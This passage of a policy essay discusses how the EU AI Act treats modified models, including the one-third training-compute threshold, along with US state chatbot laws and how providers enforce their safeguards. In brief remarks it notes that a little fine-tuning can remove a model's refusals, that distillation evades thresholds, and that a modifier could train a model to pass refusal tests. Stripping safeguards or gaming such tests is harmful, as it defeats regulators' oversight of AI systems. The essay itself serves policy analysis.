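Another part of the act is easier to get around. If a firm turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documents and technical access, and faces fines if it doesn't. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms could be enough, even if the provider knows that customers ignore it.

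In the EU, national authorities supervise most customers of AI providers. The Commission's AI Office supervises a product directly only in limited cases, mainly where the same corporate group makes both the model and the product.

### The one-third line

A firm that modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit this to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

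This bright line has advantages. A firm can tell which side it is on without hiring a lawyer, and thousands of small businesses that teach a model their house style don't have to write documentation for it. If a modifier can't know or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. That threshold is the act's 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and the guidelines' 10^23 for others.

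But the threshold is extremely high. Training computation is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training text. Fine-tuning usually leaves the model's size unchanged, so using a third of the original computation takes about a third as much text. If a provider trained a model on 10 trillion words and a customer fine-tuned it on 10 million, the customer would have used a millionth of the original computation and would need about 330,000 times as much text to reach the threshold.

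The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, which it calls forward-looking. According to Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed while drafting the guidelines that no existing modification would make a firm the provider of a model with systemic risk.

Bright lines usually fail because people stay just below them, as banks did with their 364-day promises to lend, but hardly any AI customer needs to do that here. A bigger problem is that computation is a poor measure of the risk of a small modification, because a little further training can remove a model's refusals. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes a similar criticism. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues that computation thresholds in general may quickly become a poor guide to risk as developers get more out of small models and fine-tuning.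 Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list other ways around such thresholds, including distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's output.

It is also unclear who is responsible for a modification below the line. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't address this, and interprets them as leaving the original provider responsible for a change it didn't make. If the model is open-weight, that provider may never learn of the change.

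The threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could still find that a smaller modification was significant. A second indication, based on results, would help. A modifier could run the same dangerous test requests before and after its changes. If the model refused 95 out of 100 before and only 40 after, the change would count as significant however little computation it took. This test would be harder to standardise than a count of operations. A modifier could also train the model to pass it, so the authorities would need to keep some of the requests secret.

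### American state laws

Some American states put duties directly on companies that sell AI products, whatever model they use. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which hold ongoing, human-like conversations. The operator must have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. If it knows a user is a child, it must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts.

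An operator can adopt a written procedure that changes little in practice, as many employers have done with anti-discrimination policies. California's law partly addresses this by letting injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An operator then has to consider the chance of a lawsuit as well as the chance that its provider will notice.

Another Californian law, SB 53, requires large providers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million for violating it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Many of the commitments were nearly impossible to violate because they used phrases such as "may consider". A law that punishes companies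 for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, so the state would need to set some of the frameworks' content itself.

### Can a private company judge fairly?

A provider that enforces a purpose clause writes the rule, decides what it means and punishes the customer. Liberty Global, by contrast, argued its case before two courts, which published their reasons. A provider could also abuse a vague clause to drop a customer that is building a rival product.

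This is a serious objection, but providers can reduce the danger. Before HMRC can use Britain's general anti-abuse rule, it has to ask an independent panel whether the taxpayer's conduct was reasonable. The EU's AI Office must let a company see the evidence and respond before it imposes a fine, and must publish its decision. For its heavier penalties, a provider could similarly promise written reasons, time to reply, and an appeal to someone outside the team that made the decision. If the penalty is the loss of an account, that person should be from outside the company. The clause should cover only safeguards, so that the provider can't use it in a commercial dispute.

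Full procedure takes time, and Liberty Global's lawsuit lasted more than five years. A provider should be able to pause a key it believes is stolen at once and hear the customer's side afterwards, as long as it restores access quickly if it was wrong. Even then, a mistaken suspension could badly hurt a small firm that relies on one model. The provider should then owe compensation, though few providers would agree to pay it voluntarily.

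### Will a provider punish its best customers?

Providers, like their customers, have a financial reason not to enforce safeguards. A provider that closes an account worth $50 million a year loses that revenue, while most of the harm from misuse falls on strangers. OpenAI's suspension of a small toymaker is weak evidence of how it would treat a large bank. Anthropic refused the Pentagon and suffered heavy consequences, but it also made an exception to its storage rule after its business customers objected.

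Graduated penalties help because the early steps cost the provider little. Reviewing a large bank's alerts for three months might cost the provider $200,000, and the bank would be paying. Automatic steps also help. If every missed test triggers the same response, nobody has to decide to offend an important customer. Published figures by customer size would show whether the provider made exceptions anyway.

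The heaviest penalties probably require outside pressure. The AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with $60 billion in revenue could be fined $1.8 billion, far more than the $50 million account is worth. But the provider would have to breach its own duties, and tolerating a careless customer won't always count as a breach. Independence from customers isn't enough by itself either. HMRC earns nothing from the people who enable abusive tax schemes, yet it hardly ever fined them.
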